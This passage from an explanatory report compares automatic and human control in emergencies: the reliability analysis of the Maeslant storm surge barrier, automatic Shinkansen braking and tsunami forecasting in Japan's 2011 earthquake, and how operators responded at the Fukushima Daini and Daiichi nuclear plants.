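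Waasdorp found components in the fault tree with a failure probability of zero and others with a probability of one, with no documentation to explain either. The most important failure path ran through the software that steers the dock doors, but the software's reliability value came from an outdated method. Moving the software up one reliability class reduced the calculated failure probability by a fifth, and a computer motherboard then emerged as a weak point. A single person maintains the tree, which makes it easier for a questionable assumption to go unchallenged.

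The analysis also assumes that the chance of failure is the same in any storm. This is doubtful, though convenient because the barrier has been through few severe storms. Wind, waves and surge load the gates and machinery during the same hours when staff might need to repair them. Staff may also have trouble reaching the barrier. Walraven describes an access road that, during a closure, was jammed with spectators' traffic and almost under water from the sea. Multiplying the equipment's failure probability by the staff's therefore understates the risk, as in the worked example of the flooded level sensors.

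Waasdorp listed 58 events that the analysis might have missed or underestimated, and asked experts how much such omissions could matter. Four of the nine invited experts took part. Their middle estimate for a typical omitted event was a 5% increase in the failure probability, for example from 0.01 to 0.0105. They were most worried about storm conditions, since the barrier has never closed in a storm as severe as the one it was designed for. One expert thought this alone might double the failure probability. Another gave negative values for some events involving human decisions, expecting people to make the barrier more reliable.

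The thesis also combines these estimates into a total failure probability of 0.31 to 0.34, which it presents as illustrative. The figure is misleading even as an illustration, because the formula counts the full starting probability of 0.01 again for every event on the experts' list, so the total depends mainly on how many events are listed. Adding the experts' middle estimates instead gives an increase of more than 100%, which would raise the failure probability from 0.01 to somewhat above 0.02. That would still break the legal limit, but it is far below the thesis's total. The events also overlap, and four people's judgements are weak evidence for any total.

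Official checks found that the Maeslant barrier did not meet its requirements in 2024, and Rijkswaterstaat fixed the most urgent problems that September. EenVandaag reports that two of the country's six storm surge barriers missed their legal requirements in 2025, but does not name them. Rijkswaterstaat now rates the barriers' condition as mediocre for the first time, and the Maeslant barrier's software is due for replacement. Van Waveren maintains that extra measures, including closer monitoring and the option of closing by hand, keep the country safe.

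### What closures can prove

The barrier first closed for a storm in November 2007, ten years after it opened, and closed again during Storm Pia in December 2023. Rijkswaterstaat also closes it once a year as a test. These closures give staff practice and reveal faults while there is still time to repair them, but they are too few to confirm the calculated reliability.

Suppose the barrier completed 30 closures in a row without a failure. If the true failure probability were 1 in 10, the chance of this would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the run would be good evidence against NRG's estimate. But if the probability were 3 in 100, three times the legal limit, the chance would still be 40%. Demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 100 with the usual 95% confidence would take about 300 closures without a failure. At one test a year, that would take 300 years, and most of those closures would be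 in ordinary weather.

Rijkswaterstaat therefore has to rely on component data and judgement. Experience is limited here too. Kharoubi and colleagues point out that each storm surge barrier is effectively a prototype, with its own design and surroundings. Much of the data in the Dutch analyses comes from other industries, such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Mooyaart warns that using it may draw attention to parts that matter more in those industries than at a flood barrier.

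### The Eastern Scheldt barrier

At the Eastern Scheldt barrier, which the Netherlands completed in 1986 in the south-west of the country, people decide whether to close the gates, using forecasts of the water level. If they have not acted by the time the sea reaches 3 metres above normal, an automatic system closes the gates. This is human control backed by automatic protection, unlike the Maeslant barrier, where human recovery backs up automatic control.

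The order in which people and the automation act matters because each backup can correct different kinds of failure. It does not change how often both fail in a simple calculation. If people fail one time in ten and the automation fails one time in a hundred, both fail together once in a thousand closures, whichever acts first. An automatic backup is good at correcting hesitation, a missed warning or a wrong decision, because it needs only a water level and a limit, but it cannot repair a jammed gate. People can sometimes repair the gate or find another way to move it, but they are a less dependable safeguard against a late decision.

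The Eastern Scheldt barrier has 62 gates that move vertically, each 42 metres wide, so one stuck gate leaves most of the opening closed. The Maeslant barrier has one opening and needs both of its huge gates to close it. Ships pass the Eastern Scheldt barrier through a lock, so closing it does not shut a port the size of Rotterdam, and the people in charge can close it early if they are unsure.

### Should the Maeslant barrier stay automatic?

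The best reason to keep the closing decision automatic is that people would rarely have to make it. An operator could work at the barrier for ten years without a storm closure, so Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies especially strongly here. Walraven notes that the necessary expertise is scarce and that staff can often gain it only by taking part in real operations. Training, exams and the yearly test help, but a test scheduled in advance gives little practice in deciding whether an uncertain forecast justifies a closure.

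The economic cost of closing the barrier is another reason to automate the decision. For the test in September 2026, shipping had to stop from 12:50 on Saturday until 04:25 on Sunday, according to WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*. A person who closed one of Europe's busiest ports for a surge that never came would have to justify the decision, and might be tempted to wait for one more forecast. Waasdorp reports that ships or harbour authorities can delay test closures for economic reasons, although he expects this to be rare in a real storm. At Taum Sauk, staff who knew that their level readings were wrong kept the plant running for more than two months. BOS applies thresholds that officials chose when no storm was coming, so concerns about careers or shipping schedules do not affect its decision during a storm.

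By contrast, Vrancken, Van den Berg and Dos Santos Soares (2008), in *Human factors in system reliability*, concluded from the barrier's history that "humans cannot be excluded from the operation or decision-making" in systems of this kind. They also thought that no single method could settle the question of reliability, and that reliability has to come from continuous improvement, open consultation with a range of experts and a clear awareness of each method's limits.

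The evidence strongly supports keeping people involved in operating the barrier. By calculation, it cannot meet its legal limit on failure probability without human recovery, and van Waveren responds to doubts about the software by saying that people can close the gates without it. The conditions also suit human recovery unusually well. Forecasts show a storm surge well before it arrives, so staff can be in place, and the closure itself takes hours, whereas a pilot surprised by a false reading may have seconds. By Bainbridge's reasoning, people are most useful in this slower kind of emergency.

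The case for involving people in the decision is weaker, at least while BOS has good data. The fault tree includes missing water-level data, in which case a person may have to decide using a neighbouring gauge, a telephone call or a look at the river. When the data are available and the forecast exceeds the threshold, the main thing a person can do is delay the closure. If staff wrongly stopped one necessary closure in 100, they would use up the entire legal allowance for failure. The sensible rule would be to make it easy for staff to start or complete a closure by hand and difficult to cancel one.

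Rising seas will make the division of work harder to maintain. Mooyaart calculates that a sea-level rise of about 25 centimetres could make it economically worthwhile to tighten the limit tenfold, back to the original 1 in 1,000. If the fault tree gives a failure probability of 0.07, staff could then fail in only one of every 70 recovery attempts. No one has shown that they can come close to that reliability in a storm. More frequent closures would give them more practice, but most of the improvement would have to come from the software and machinery.

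## Earthquakes in Japan: automatic train braking and tsunami warnings

A train driver has seconds at most to react to an earthquake, whereas the Maeslant barrier's staff have hours to repair a fault before a storm surge. Emergency braking in an earthquake is therefore automatic on Japan's high-speed lines. It worked well on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast. Reactors in the region also shut down automatically. However, the earthquake was too large for the instruments used for Japan's tsunami warnings, so the first forecasts were far too low. Forecasters corrected them using measurements of the sea.

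### How the trains stop

An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel fast and shake the ground weakly, and S waves, which travel about half as fast and do most of the damage. The delay between their arrivals grows with distance from the source. In a 2004 earthquake in Niigata Prefecture, the S waves reached a railway 16 km from the source about 2.2 seconds after the P waves, according to estimates in the Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Train Derailment Accident between Urasa station and Nagaoka station* (2007). At that rate, each additional 7 or 8 km adds about a second to the delay.

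JR East, which runs the Shinkansen high-speed lines in eastern Japan, had 97 seismographs in March 2011, 81 along the tracks and 16 on the coast, according to its *Annual Report 2011*. A coastal seismograph can detect an offshore earthquake and send a signal inland well before the seismic waves arrive there.

A computer estimates the earthquake's location and size from the first P waves and stops the trains if the predicted shaking could damage the line. It also stops them if the measured shaking exceeds a fixed limit. In both cases, substations cut the power, and each train brakes automatically when it detects the loss. This design is fail-safe because a power cut from any other cause also stops the trains.

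A train travelling at 270 km/h (75 m/s) that brakes at 1 m/s² for 10 seconds before the strong shaking arrives would slow to 65 m/s. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the train would lose about a quarter of its energy (1 − (65/75)² ≈ 0.25). If a driver spent four of those seconds noticing the first tremor and reaching for the brake, the train would lose only about 15%. This comparison understates the advantage of automatic braking, because a driver feels nothing until the waves reach the train, whereas the coastal instruments can start the brakes before that.

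### The trains in March 2011

An instrument on Kinkazan, an island close to the epicentre, was the first to detect the 2011 earthquake. It registered the P waves at 14:46:39, but the estimate based on them was too low to trigger a power cut. The fault broke in stages over a length of about 400 km, so the first waves gave little indication of the final size. The power went off at 14:47:03, when the shaking at Kinkazan passed the fixed limit of 120 gal, about an eighth of the acceleration of gravity, and this stopped the trains.

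The 24-second delay used up much of the available warning, but the power cut still came 12 to 22 seconds before shaking along the line reached the level at which company rules require trains to stop. Ten trains carrying passengers were running between stations on the stretch with the strongest shaking, at least six of them at about 270 km/h. All ten stopped without derailing, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Train Derailment Accident in the premises of Sendai station* (2013).

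One test train derailed, although the Mineta Transportation Institute writes that no trains did. It was entering Sendai at 72 km/h with 13 staff aboard when its driver felt a violent shake and saw a stop signal in his cab at the same moment. He applied the emergency brake, but the automatic brake had probably already come on. The train had slowed to about 14 km/h when two of its 40 axles left the rails, and nobody was hurt. The viaduct beneath the train had swayed in resonance with the earthquake.

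The test train braked at about 1.1 m/s², according to its recorder. At the same rate, the fastest trains would still have been travelling at 180 to 220 km/h when the strong shaking arrived. Braking would have removed a third to a half of their kinetic energy, but it cannot fully explain why they stayed on the rails. The board also credits the strengthening of viaducts after an earlier derailment.

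The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issued a public early warning at 14:46:49. An inspector on the test train received it on his phone, probably before the brakes came on, and braced himself. JR East's braking system did not yet use JMA warnings. If it had cut the power as soon as this one was issued, every train would have started braking about 14 seconds sooner. The fast trains would have been about 55 km/h slower when the strong shaking arrived, and the test train would probably have stopped before it derailed. JR East added 30 observation points in August 2012 and connected the JMA's warnings to its system that October.

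### Derailments that braking could not prevent

The 2004 earthquake began 13 km underground and less than 10 km from the track, almost directly beneath a train running at 204 km/h. A trackside instrument raised the alarm within about a second of detecting the P waves, according to *Earthquake Early Warning and Derailment of Shinkansen Train* (2005). The power failed at 17:56:03.2, the brake command followed at 17:56:04.7, and the S waves arrived about 0.3 seconds later. The train had hardly slowed when it derailed, and it slid for about 1.6 km. None of the 154 people aboard was hurt, partly because some derailed wheels and nearby parts happened to grip the rails between them, which kept the train from straying far.

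The automatic power cut was still useful because it also stopped other trains. The last car of the derailed train was leaning over the opposite track, where another train could have hit it. The nearest train heading toward the derailed train stopped at Nagaoka, about 6 km away.

After 2004, JR East fitted its Shinkansen cars with L-shaped guides that catch the rail if a wheel comes off it. It also installed a device that detects a loss of power about a second sooner. A train moving at 204 km/h travels 57 metres in a second.

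| | October 2004 | March 2011, test train | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed when braking began | 204 km/h | 72 km/h | 154 km/h |
| Speed when the train derailed | About 200 km/h | About 14 km/h | Stopped |
| Axles off the rails | 22 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 60 of 68 |
| People hurt | None of 154 | None of 13 | 6 of 80, slightly |

The 2022 derailment shows a different limitation, since the train had already stopped and faster braking could not have helped. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Fukushima shook it so hard that most of its wheels left the rails. On ten of the derailed axles, the guides or similar parts had climbed over the rail, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *鉄道事故調査報告書 説明資料* (2024), a briefing on its accident report. The remedy was to strengthen structures, and JR East (2023) brought forward work on a vulnerable type of bridge support, although The Nation's *Tohoku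 Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake’s 2nd jolt* had suggested that the derailment would lead the company to re-examine its braking system.

In Kumamoto in 2016, a train driver felt jolts at 78 km/h and braked at once, but all six cars still derailed, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Train Derailment Accident between Kumamoto station and Kumamoto General Train Depot* (2017).

Automatic braking suits this emergency because the decision only requires comparing a measurement with a limit, there is less time than a person needs to react, and stopping is usually safe. A false alarm delays passengers but does not strain the machinery the way it did at Taum Sauk, so engineers can set the limits cautiously.

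### Why the tsunami forecasts were too low

A tsunami can reach the Japanese coast within minutes, so the JMA aims to issue its first warning about three minutes after an earthquake. A computer calculates the earthquake's location and magnitude, then searches a database of simulated tsunamis for the closest match. This gives a forecast height for each of 66 stretches of coast.

The agency's first magnitude estimate on 11 March was 7.9, and the final value was 9.0. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the first estimate implied. The agency's quick method uses the strongest shaking with a period of up to about five seconds. In the largest earthquakes, the additional energy appears mainly in slower waves, so the calculated magnitude stops rising properly above about 8, an effect called saturation. The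 seismometers accurately measured the wrong quantity, as the pressurizer gauge did at Three Mile Island.

Forecasters also found the magnitude of 7.9 plausible because research had predicted an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013).

The agency normally checks its first magnitude estimate about 15 minutes later with a slower method, which uses long-period waves and does not saturate in the same way. But the shaking had driven most of Japan's broadband seismometers, which record those waves, beyond their range. Because of this common-cause failure across the national network, the agency never made the planned correction.

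| Time | Forecast for Miyagi | Forecast for Iwate and Fukushima | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49–14:50 | 6 m | 3 m | Magnitude of 7.9 |
| 15:14 | Over 10 m | 6 m | Buoy off Kamaishi |
| 15:30–15:31 | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Buoys and coastal tide gauges |

Tide gauges recorded tsunami heights of at least 8.6 metres in Miyagi, 8.5 in Iwate and 9.3 in Fukushima. The true peaks may have been higher, because the waves damaged the gauges or washed them away. The gauge at Ofunato in Iwate recorded 8 metres before its data stopped, and surveyors later found marks nearby showing that the water had reached up to 16 metres.

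### How forecasters corrected them

At about 15:10, a satellite-positioned buoy 10 km off Kamaishi, in Iwate, recorded a rapid rise in the sea. Forecasters let this independent evidence override the calculated tsunami heights and raised the warnings four minutes later, without waiting for a better magnitude. With the magnitude still at 7.9, a search of the database would have kept returning heights that were too low. The forecasters raised the warnings again at 15:30 as more buoys and tide gauges responded. By about 15:40 they had calculated a magnitude of 8.8 from seismometers around the world, but the warnings were already at the highest level, so they put off announcing the figure until 17:48 and concentrated on updating the warnings.

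But the correction came late. A tsunami in water of depth *h* travels at about √(*gh*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration. If the water between the buoy and the shore averaged 100 metres deep, an assumed figure, the wave moved at about 31 m/s and reached land in a little over five minutes. The second warning would then have come only a minute or so before the wave reached the nearest part of the coast, although people farther away had longer.

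Better evidence was available sooner. Seabed pressure gauges lay farther offshore than the buoy, but the agency had no established procedure for using them to update a warning. Segawa reports in *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings* that the agency's observatory at Matsushiro had calculated a magnitude of 9.0 ten minutes after the earthquake. If forecasters had acted on that figure at once, they could have raised the warnings up to 18 minutes earlier. But they would have had to trust one observatory over a plausible official value, which is much easier to recommend in hindsight.

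About 20,000 people died or went missing in the disaster, and nobody knows how many would have survived with an accurate first warning. The Japan Meteorological Agency accepts that its forecasts may have led some people to think the seawalls would protect them. It also announced early waves as small as 0.2 metres, which may have led people to delay or interrupt their evacuation. Some people never received the corrected forecasts. Power cuts silenced some warning broadcasts, and a disaster official in the city of Iwaki said many residents had heard none, according to the South China Morning Post's *Lessons from Japan’s 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake*.

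The agency changed its system in March 2013. If its checks suggest that the first magnitude estimate may be too low, it now assumes the largest earthquake expected in the area and describes the coming waves as "Huge" or "High" without giving a height. One of these checks, applied to accelerometer data from 2011, gives a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds, in time for the first warning. The agency also installed three deep-water buoys and 80 seismometers that can measure very strong shaking without going off scale. It no longer publishes the heights of small early waves while a major warning is in force.

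These rules are designed to make the first warning more likely to be too high than too low, because a correction may not reach people who have lost power. This leads to some unnecessary evacuations, and people who go through several may become slower to respond. Experts advising the agency could not agree on whether a first warning should include heights, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Agency to issue tsunami warnings based on worst-case scenarios*. Some preferred simply to tell people to run to higher ground.

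### False and missed early warnings

The message on the inspector's phone came from a separate public service that warns of strong shaking a few seconds ahead. This service also underestimated the earthquake. The warning went to the Tohoku region in the north-east, but shaking was also severe around Utsunomiya, farther south.

In the following weeks, the service produced both false and missed warnings. Aftershocks were so frequent that the software sometimes treated two small earthquakes in different places as one large one, and warned of strong shaking that did not occur. Damaged instruments, broken data links and power cuts made the remaining data harder to interpret.

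In 2016 the JMA introduced a method that is better at separating simultaneous earthquakes. Since 2018 it has also predicted the shaking at a location directly from shaking measured nearby, without estimating the earthquake's source or magnitude. Like the fixed limit that stopped the trains in 2011, this second method relies on measured shaking. It gives less warning than a correct early estimate of the source and magnitude, but it still works when that estimate is wrong.

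More distant sensors can recover some of the lost time. In 2016, a Japanese research institute began monitoring earthquakes with seismographs on the Pacific seabed, and by 2023 JR East was using seabed data to stop its trains.

### After the trains stopped

Stopping a train does not necessarily make it safe when a tsunami is about to hit the coast. On several coastal lines in 2011, crews led passengers to higher ground, and the waves later wrecked some of the empty trains. JR East (2015) reports that no passengers died at its stations or aboard its trains. That count does not include what happened to people after they left, so it does not measure how well each evacuation went. The automatic brakes could not detect whether a train had stopped in the tsunami's path, so someone had to decide whether the passengers should stay aboard.

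Investigators recorded in more detail what the crew did after the 2004 derailment. The driver's radio had failed, so the conductor brought him a mobile phone to call the dispatcher. The conductor told passengers to stay aboard because of aftershocks. One passenger was alone in the last car, which was leaning at about 30 degrees, and the door from the next car had jammed. The driver and a railway employee travelling on the train climbed down, entered the car from outside and brought the passenger to safety. The crew also switched off unneeded equipment to save the batteries. Passengers began a two-hour walk along the viaduct to Nagaoka almost four hours after the earthquake, when more staff had arrived.

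Driverless trains have no crew to do this. *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake* (Ishida and Ogawa, 2024) describes a driverless train that derailed after a dispatcher responded to an early warning by pressing a button to stop every train on the line. Eight of the train's 29 passengers were hurt.

People also had to decide when trains could run again. Seismographs can show that shaking exceeded a limit, but inspectors have to check the track, viaducts and power poles for damage. After the 2011 earthquake, a fuel shortage disrupted the use of many of the inspectors' road vehicles, according to Japan's Reconstruction Agency. JR East reopened the Tohoku Shinkansen in stages from 15 March, closed it again after a strong aftershock on 7 April, and restored the whole line on 29 April, 49 days after the earthquake.

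The 2022 repairs took about four weeks. The whole line reopened on 14 April, and JR East planned to run a normal timetable from 13 May, according to its notice to passengers, *福島県沖地震に伴う東北新幹線の被害と復旧状況等について* (2022). The company decided to keep trains below their usual speed near the derailment site until it finished investigating there.

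## Two nuclear plants in the 2011 tsunami: Fukushima Daini and Fukushima Daiichi

The 2011 earthquake also triggered automatic shutdowns at two nuclear plants 12 km apart on the Fukushima coast, both owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). All seven running reactors, four at Fukushima Daini and three at Fukushima Daiichi, shut down as designed. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later and flooded equipment that both plants needed for cooling. Within four days, the staff at Daini had brought all four reactors to a safe, cold state. At Daiichi, three reactors melted down and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

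The two plants had the same owner and faced the same tsunami, but Daini kept some electricity and its instruments, while the reactors that melted down at Daiichi lost most or all of theirs. This difference makes it hard to credit Daini's success to better leadership alone.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down

Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after shutdown, as it did at Three Mile Island. After an hour, this heat is still about 1% of full power, and after a day it is a little under half a percent. Each Daini reactor produced 3,293 megawatts of heat at full power, so after an hour it was still producing about 33 megawatts. At atmospheric pressure, boiling away a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 megajoules, so this heat could boil off

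33 ÷ 2.26 ≈ 15 kilograms a second,

or about 53 tonnes an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the level drops below the top of the fuel. The metal tubes around the fuel then overheat and react with steam, which produces hydrogen and still more heat, and eventually the fuel melts.

The reactors at both plants boil water around the core and send the steam straight to the turbine. If the main steam lines close, relief valves release the steam into the suppression pool, a large pool of water inside the containment, where the steam condenses. Electric pumps then pass the pool's water through heat exchangers, and other pumps bring in seawater to carry the heat away.

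The staff therefore had to keep the fuel under water and move heat from the pool to the sea. Pumps driven by the reactor's steam could supply water for a while without mains electricity. But once the pool came close to boiling, it would stop condensing steam, and the pressure would rise until weaker pumps could no longer force water into the reactor.

### What the tsunami left working

The earthquake cut every outside power line to Daiichi, and the plant's diesel generators started within about a minute. The main wave arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake. It was about 13 metres high, while the ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the reference sea level, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Water poured through doors, hatches and air intakes into the lower floors, which held generators, switchboards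 and batteries. Every generator except one at Unit 6 stopped, and without battery power, even the cooling systems designed to run without mains electricity failed one after another, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*.

At Daini the wave was about 9 metres high and most of the site stood at 12 metres, but water ran up a road at the southern end and flooded part of Unit 1. It also flooded most of the cooling-pump buildings by the shore.

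| | Daini, Units 1–4 | Daiichi, Units 1–4 | Daiichi, Units 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors running before the earthquake | Four | Three | None |
| Outside power | One line | None | None |
| Working diesel generators | Three | None | One |
| Batteries | Working | Flooded, except at Unit 3 | Unit 5's ran down within about a day |
| Control room instruments | Working | Dark at Units 1 and 2; working at Unit 3 until its batteries ran down | Limited at Unit 5 until power returned |
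| Cooling by seawater | One of eight systems | None | Lost, later restored |

Flooding caused common-cause failures at both plants. The surviving generator at Daiichi Unit 6 was air-cooled, so it did not depend on the flooded seawater pumps, and it stood above the water.

TEPCO also had some warning of the flood risk. The original designs assumed a tsunami of 3 to 4 metres, but TEPCO's trial calculations in 2008 had produced flood heights of up to 15.7 metres at Daiichi and 15.5 at Daini. The National Research Council blamed TEPCO and its regulator for failing to protect critical equipment despite mounting evidence.

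A commission set up by Japan's parliament thought the earthquake might have damaged pipes in Daiichi's Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, but the government's investigators found no major earthquake damage, according to Eco-Business' *Final report of government investigation panel on Fukushima accident released*.

### Daini: keeping the fuel under water

Daini's site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, expected a tsunami, so he posted lookouts on a terrace and ordered workers away from the shore. As the water came in, operators saw the indicator lamps for the cooling pumps go out one by one. The shift supervisor for Units 3 and 4 noticed that one lamp was still lit, for one of Unit 3's two cooling systems, and had his crew start that system. The next day, Unit 3 reached cold shutdown, with its water below 100°C.

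The Japanese government's Investigation Committee, in *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, reconstructed how the other three units recovered. Between 15:36 and 16:06, operators started a steam-driven pump at each of the four reactors. They then had to deal with a false reading at Unit 1, where a printer had recorded low water in the reactor and an alarm indicated high pressure in the containment. Together these suggested a leak, so Masuda notified the authorities. But radiation in the containment was not rising, so his staff ruled out a leak within about 45 minutes.

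The tsunami caused the false low-water message by flooding a switchboard, which cut the current to the message's circuit. The circuit was designed to lose current when the water level fell, so a loss of power produced the same message as low water. Daini's staff discovered the mistake because they had another instrument to check.

The steam-driven pumps might have failed at any time, so the shift supervisors prepared a replacement while the pumps were still running. They chose the make-up water system, which was not designed to cool a reactor but which TEPCO had adapted for emergencies. Its pumps could push water into the reactor only when the reactor's pressure was below about 0.7 megapascals, roughly a tenth of normal operating pressure, so the crews opened the relief valves repeatedly to lower the pressure in steps.

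At Unit 1 the flood had disabled half the power supply, so the control room could not set up the usual route for the water. At 22:09 two operators set off for the third floor of the reactor building, where they opened two valves by hand. The crew then tested the make-up pumps. The first three tests failed because the reactor's pressure was still too high, at 0.85, 0.80 and 0.71 megapascals. The fourth, at 0.65 megapascals, succeeded. The failures did no harm because the steam-driven pump was still supplying water.

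Shortly before 4:00 the suppression pool reached about 96°C, and the emergency procedures called for reducing the pressure rapidly. Doing so would release a lot of steam and lower the water level, so the crew started the make-up pumps and confirmed that water was entering the reactor before they opened the valves. Kawamura and Narabayashi (2021), in *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response*, report that the water stayed above the fuel throughout. A sample taken on 14 March contained about as much radioactive iodine as one from February, which is good evidence that the fuel remained intact.

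The written procedures were less helpful when they contradicted each other. One called for drawing water for the steam-driven pump from the suppression pool when the pool's level was high. Another prohibited this when the water was above 60°C, because hot water could damage the pump. Unit 4's crew found the second instruction only while preparing for a possible blackout, when the pool was already at about 70°C. They then switched back to the storage tank. When the Investigation Committee later asked which instruction was right, nobody at the plant or TEPCO's head office could give a clear answer.

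### Daini: restoring the cooling

The make-up pumps kept the fuel covered but did not remove heat from the plant. The suppression pool at Unit 1 passed 100°C at 5:22 on 12 March. Operators gained time by adding cool water to the pool through a system designed to control flammable gas, and by spraying water inside the containment. They also prepared to release steam from the containment, which would have let some radioactive material escape, but never had to.

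Repairs began with an inspection on foot. Masuda waited until about 20:00, more than four hours after the first wave, to send teams out because of aftershocks and the danger of another tsunami. They went to the reactor and turbine buildings first, then entered the pump buildings by the shore at about 22:00. They worked in the dark among debris and open hatches while colleagues watched the sea on monitors and stayed in contact by phone. In several buildings, the teams found watermarks above the tops of switchboards 2.3 metres tall.

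Before dawn, staff began testing the electrical insulation of the flooded pump motors to find out which they could still use. At Unit 1, they chose to repair the cooling system that still had a power supply. At Units 2 and 4, they chose the system that needed fewer new motors. Units 1 and 4 needed three motors each, while Unit 2 needed only a power supply. *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response* (Masuda, 2014) describes a military cargo plane bringing motors from the manufacturer Toshiba, and trucks bringing others from another TEPCO plant.

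Electricity was still available elsewhere on the site, but the flood had destroyed most of the switchboards that fed the pumps. Within a day, about 200 people laid roughly 9 km of heavy temporary cable by hand, connecting the pumps to surviving switchboards and generator trucks. Masuda estimates that the job would normally take 20 people more than a month, which is at least 600 person-days, compared with about 200 in the emergency.

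The recovery team first prioritized Unit 2, whose readings had risen most sharply, but moved Unit 1 ahead of it as conditions at Unit 1 worsened. Unit 1's cooling restarted at 1:24 on 14 March. All four units were in cold shutdown by 7:15 on 15 March, about 88 hours after the earthquake.

### Daiichi Unit 1: a fail-safe state that stopped the cooling

Unit 1, the oldest reactor at Daiichi, had two isolation condensers instead of a steam-driven cooling pump like those at Daini. In an isolation condenser, steam from the reactor passes through pipes in a tank of water, condenses and flows back by gravity. The condenser needs no pump, but its valves must be open. Both condensers started automatically after the earthquake. They cooled the reactor faster than the procedures allowed, so operators shut both down and then used one intermittently.

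The valves' fail-safe logic was meant to keep steam from escaping the reactor through a broken pipe. If the logic circuit lost power, it signaled all four of a condenser's valves to close, just as it would if a pipe had broken. That was reasonable for a real break, but during the flood it cut off Unit 1's cooling.

How far the valves closed depended on which electrical supply failed first. They needed 20 to 30 seconds to close, and the two inside the containment used a different supply from the logic circuit. That supply probably lasted long enough to close them most of the way. Nobody could reach these two valves to open them by hand, so they could not be reopened without power. Their exact position was still unknown when the National Research Council wrote its report. The condenser may have provided a little cooling, since some water had boiled away from its tank.

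Unit 2 lost its power supplies in a more fortunate order. Operators had started its steam-driven pump just before the power went out, and the valves apparently lost power before the logic could close them. The pump ran for almost three days, although nobody could control it.

The operators of Unit 1 did not know that their condenser had stopped. Their control room was dark, and their procedures depended on working instruments and controls. They read the manuals by torchlight and found no instructions for a complete loss of power. The table compares what the operators and the site's emergency centre believed with later estimates of the reactor's condition.

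| Time on 11 March | What staff saw or believed | Probable condition of the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| After the power failed | The operators assume the condenser is working | Almost no cooling |
| About 18:00 to 18:25 | Some power returns and panel lights show closed valves; operators open two and see steam, then close one again | Water reaches the top of the fuel |
| About 18:30 | The operators conclude that the condenser is not working | Fuel damage begins about 20 minutes later |
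| 21:19 | A gauge shows water 20 cm above the fuel | Water has probably fallen below the bottom of the fuel |
| 23:50 | The emergency centre understands that the condenser has stopped | The core is badly damaged |

The gauge reading at 21:19 was false but plausible. The instrument compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a column of water in a reference pipe, which should stay full to a fixed height *H*. If the water in the reactor is at height *h*, the pressure difference is ρ*g*(*H* − *h*), where ρ is the density of water and *g* is gravitational acceleration. The instrument uses this difference to calculate *h*. If heat boils away a length *x* of the reference column, the difference falls to ρ*g*(*H* − *x* − *h*), and the display shows *h* + *x* instead of *h*. This probably happened at Unit 1. The transmitters at Taum Sauk also gave false levels because a height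 their designers had assumed was fixed had changed.

The operators had told the emergency centre that the condenser was working, but not that they had closed a valve again at 18:25. The independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) found that their later doubts about the condenser never reached the centre as the control room's agreed view, and that the 27 people around the centre's table did not share information well. When the operators asked for batteries to open the relief valves, a staff member at the centre did not realise the request was urgent, and no one acted on it for several hours.

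The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, sensed the danger early and at about 17:10 ordered staff to prepare to inject water with fire engines, which no procedure covered. No team in the emergency centre was clearly responsible for this, so preparations did not start until dawn. Fresh water began to enter the reactor at 5:46 on 12 March, about 11 hours after fuel damage began, and only part of it reached the core.

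### Daiichi Unit 3: stopping one pump before another was ready

Unit 3's batteries survived the flood, so its operators could still see the water level and control a steam-driven pump. They switched off less important equipment to save power and kept the pump running for about 20 hours. After it stopped on 12 March, a larger steam-driven emergency pump started automatically when the water level fell. The operators sent most of its flow back to the suppression pool so that it would not keep stopping and starting. The National Research Council considered this approach unusual but effective.

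That evening the battery for the level gauge ran down. The reactor's pressure had fallen so far that the emergency pump was turning slowly, and operators feared it might break and leak steam. They decided to switch to a diesel fire pump. At 2:45 on 13 March they stopped the emergency pump and then tried to open the relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low enough for the fire pump. The valves did not open, and they could not restart the emergency pump, probably because its battery was almost flat.

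At Daini Unit 1, the crew kept the old pump running while they tried to inject water by other means, and they failed three times before succeeding. At Daiichi Unit 3, the crew stopped the old pump before discovering that they could not inject water by other means, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours.

Yoshida did not learn for over an hour that the pump had stopped. In the noisy emergency centre, someone then misheard the word for "manually" as "automatically". An automatic stop would have been less worrying, because the pump was designed to start and stop by itself. Staff spent almost two hours collecting batteries from their own cars and another hour connecting them, wearing masks and working by torchlight.

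This override differs from the one at Three Mile Island, where the pumps would have kept the core covered if the operators had left them running. At Unit 3, the emergency pump might soon have failed anyway. The National Research Council also doubted that the operators' plan could have worked even with the relief valves open, because the reactor's pressure was rising quickly and the fire pump was weak. The operators' clearest mistake was stopping the working pump without testing its replacement. If they had tried the relief valves first, they would have found the fault while water was still entering the reactor.

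### Daiichi Unit 2: two days without a pool reading

Without instruments, nobody could confirm that the steam-driven pump at Unit 2 was running, so the emergency centre thought this reactor was in more danger than Unit 1 and gave it more attention. At about 22:00 on 11 March, workers went into the reactor building and found that the water was 3.4 metres above the fuel. The centre then realised that the pump was working.

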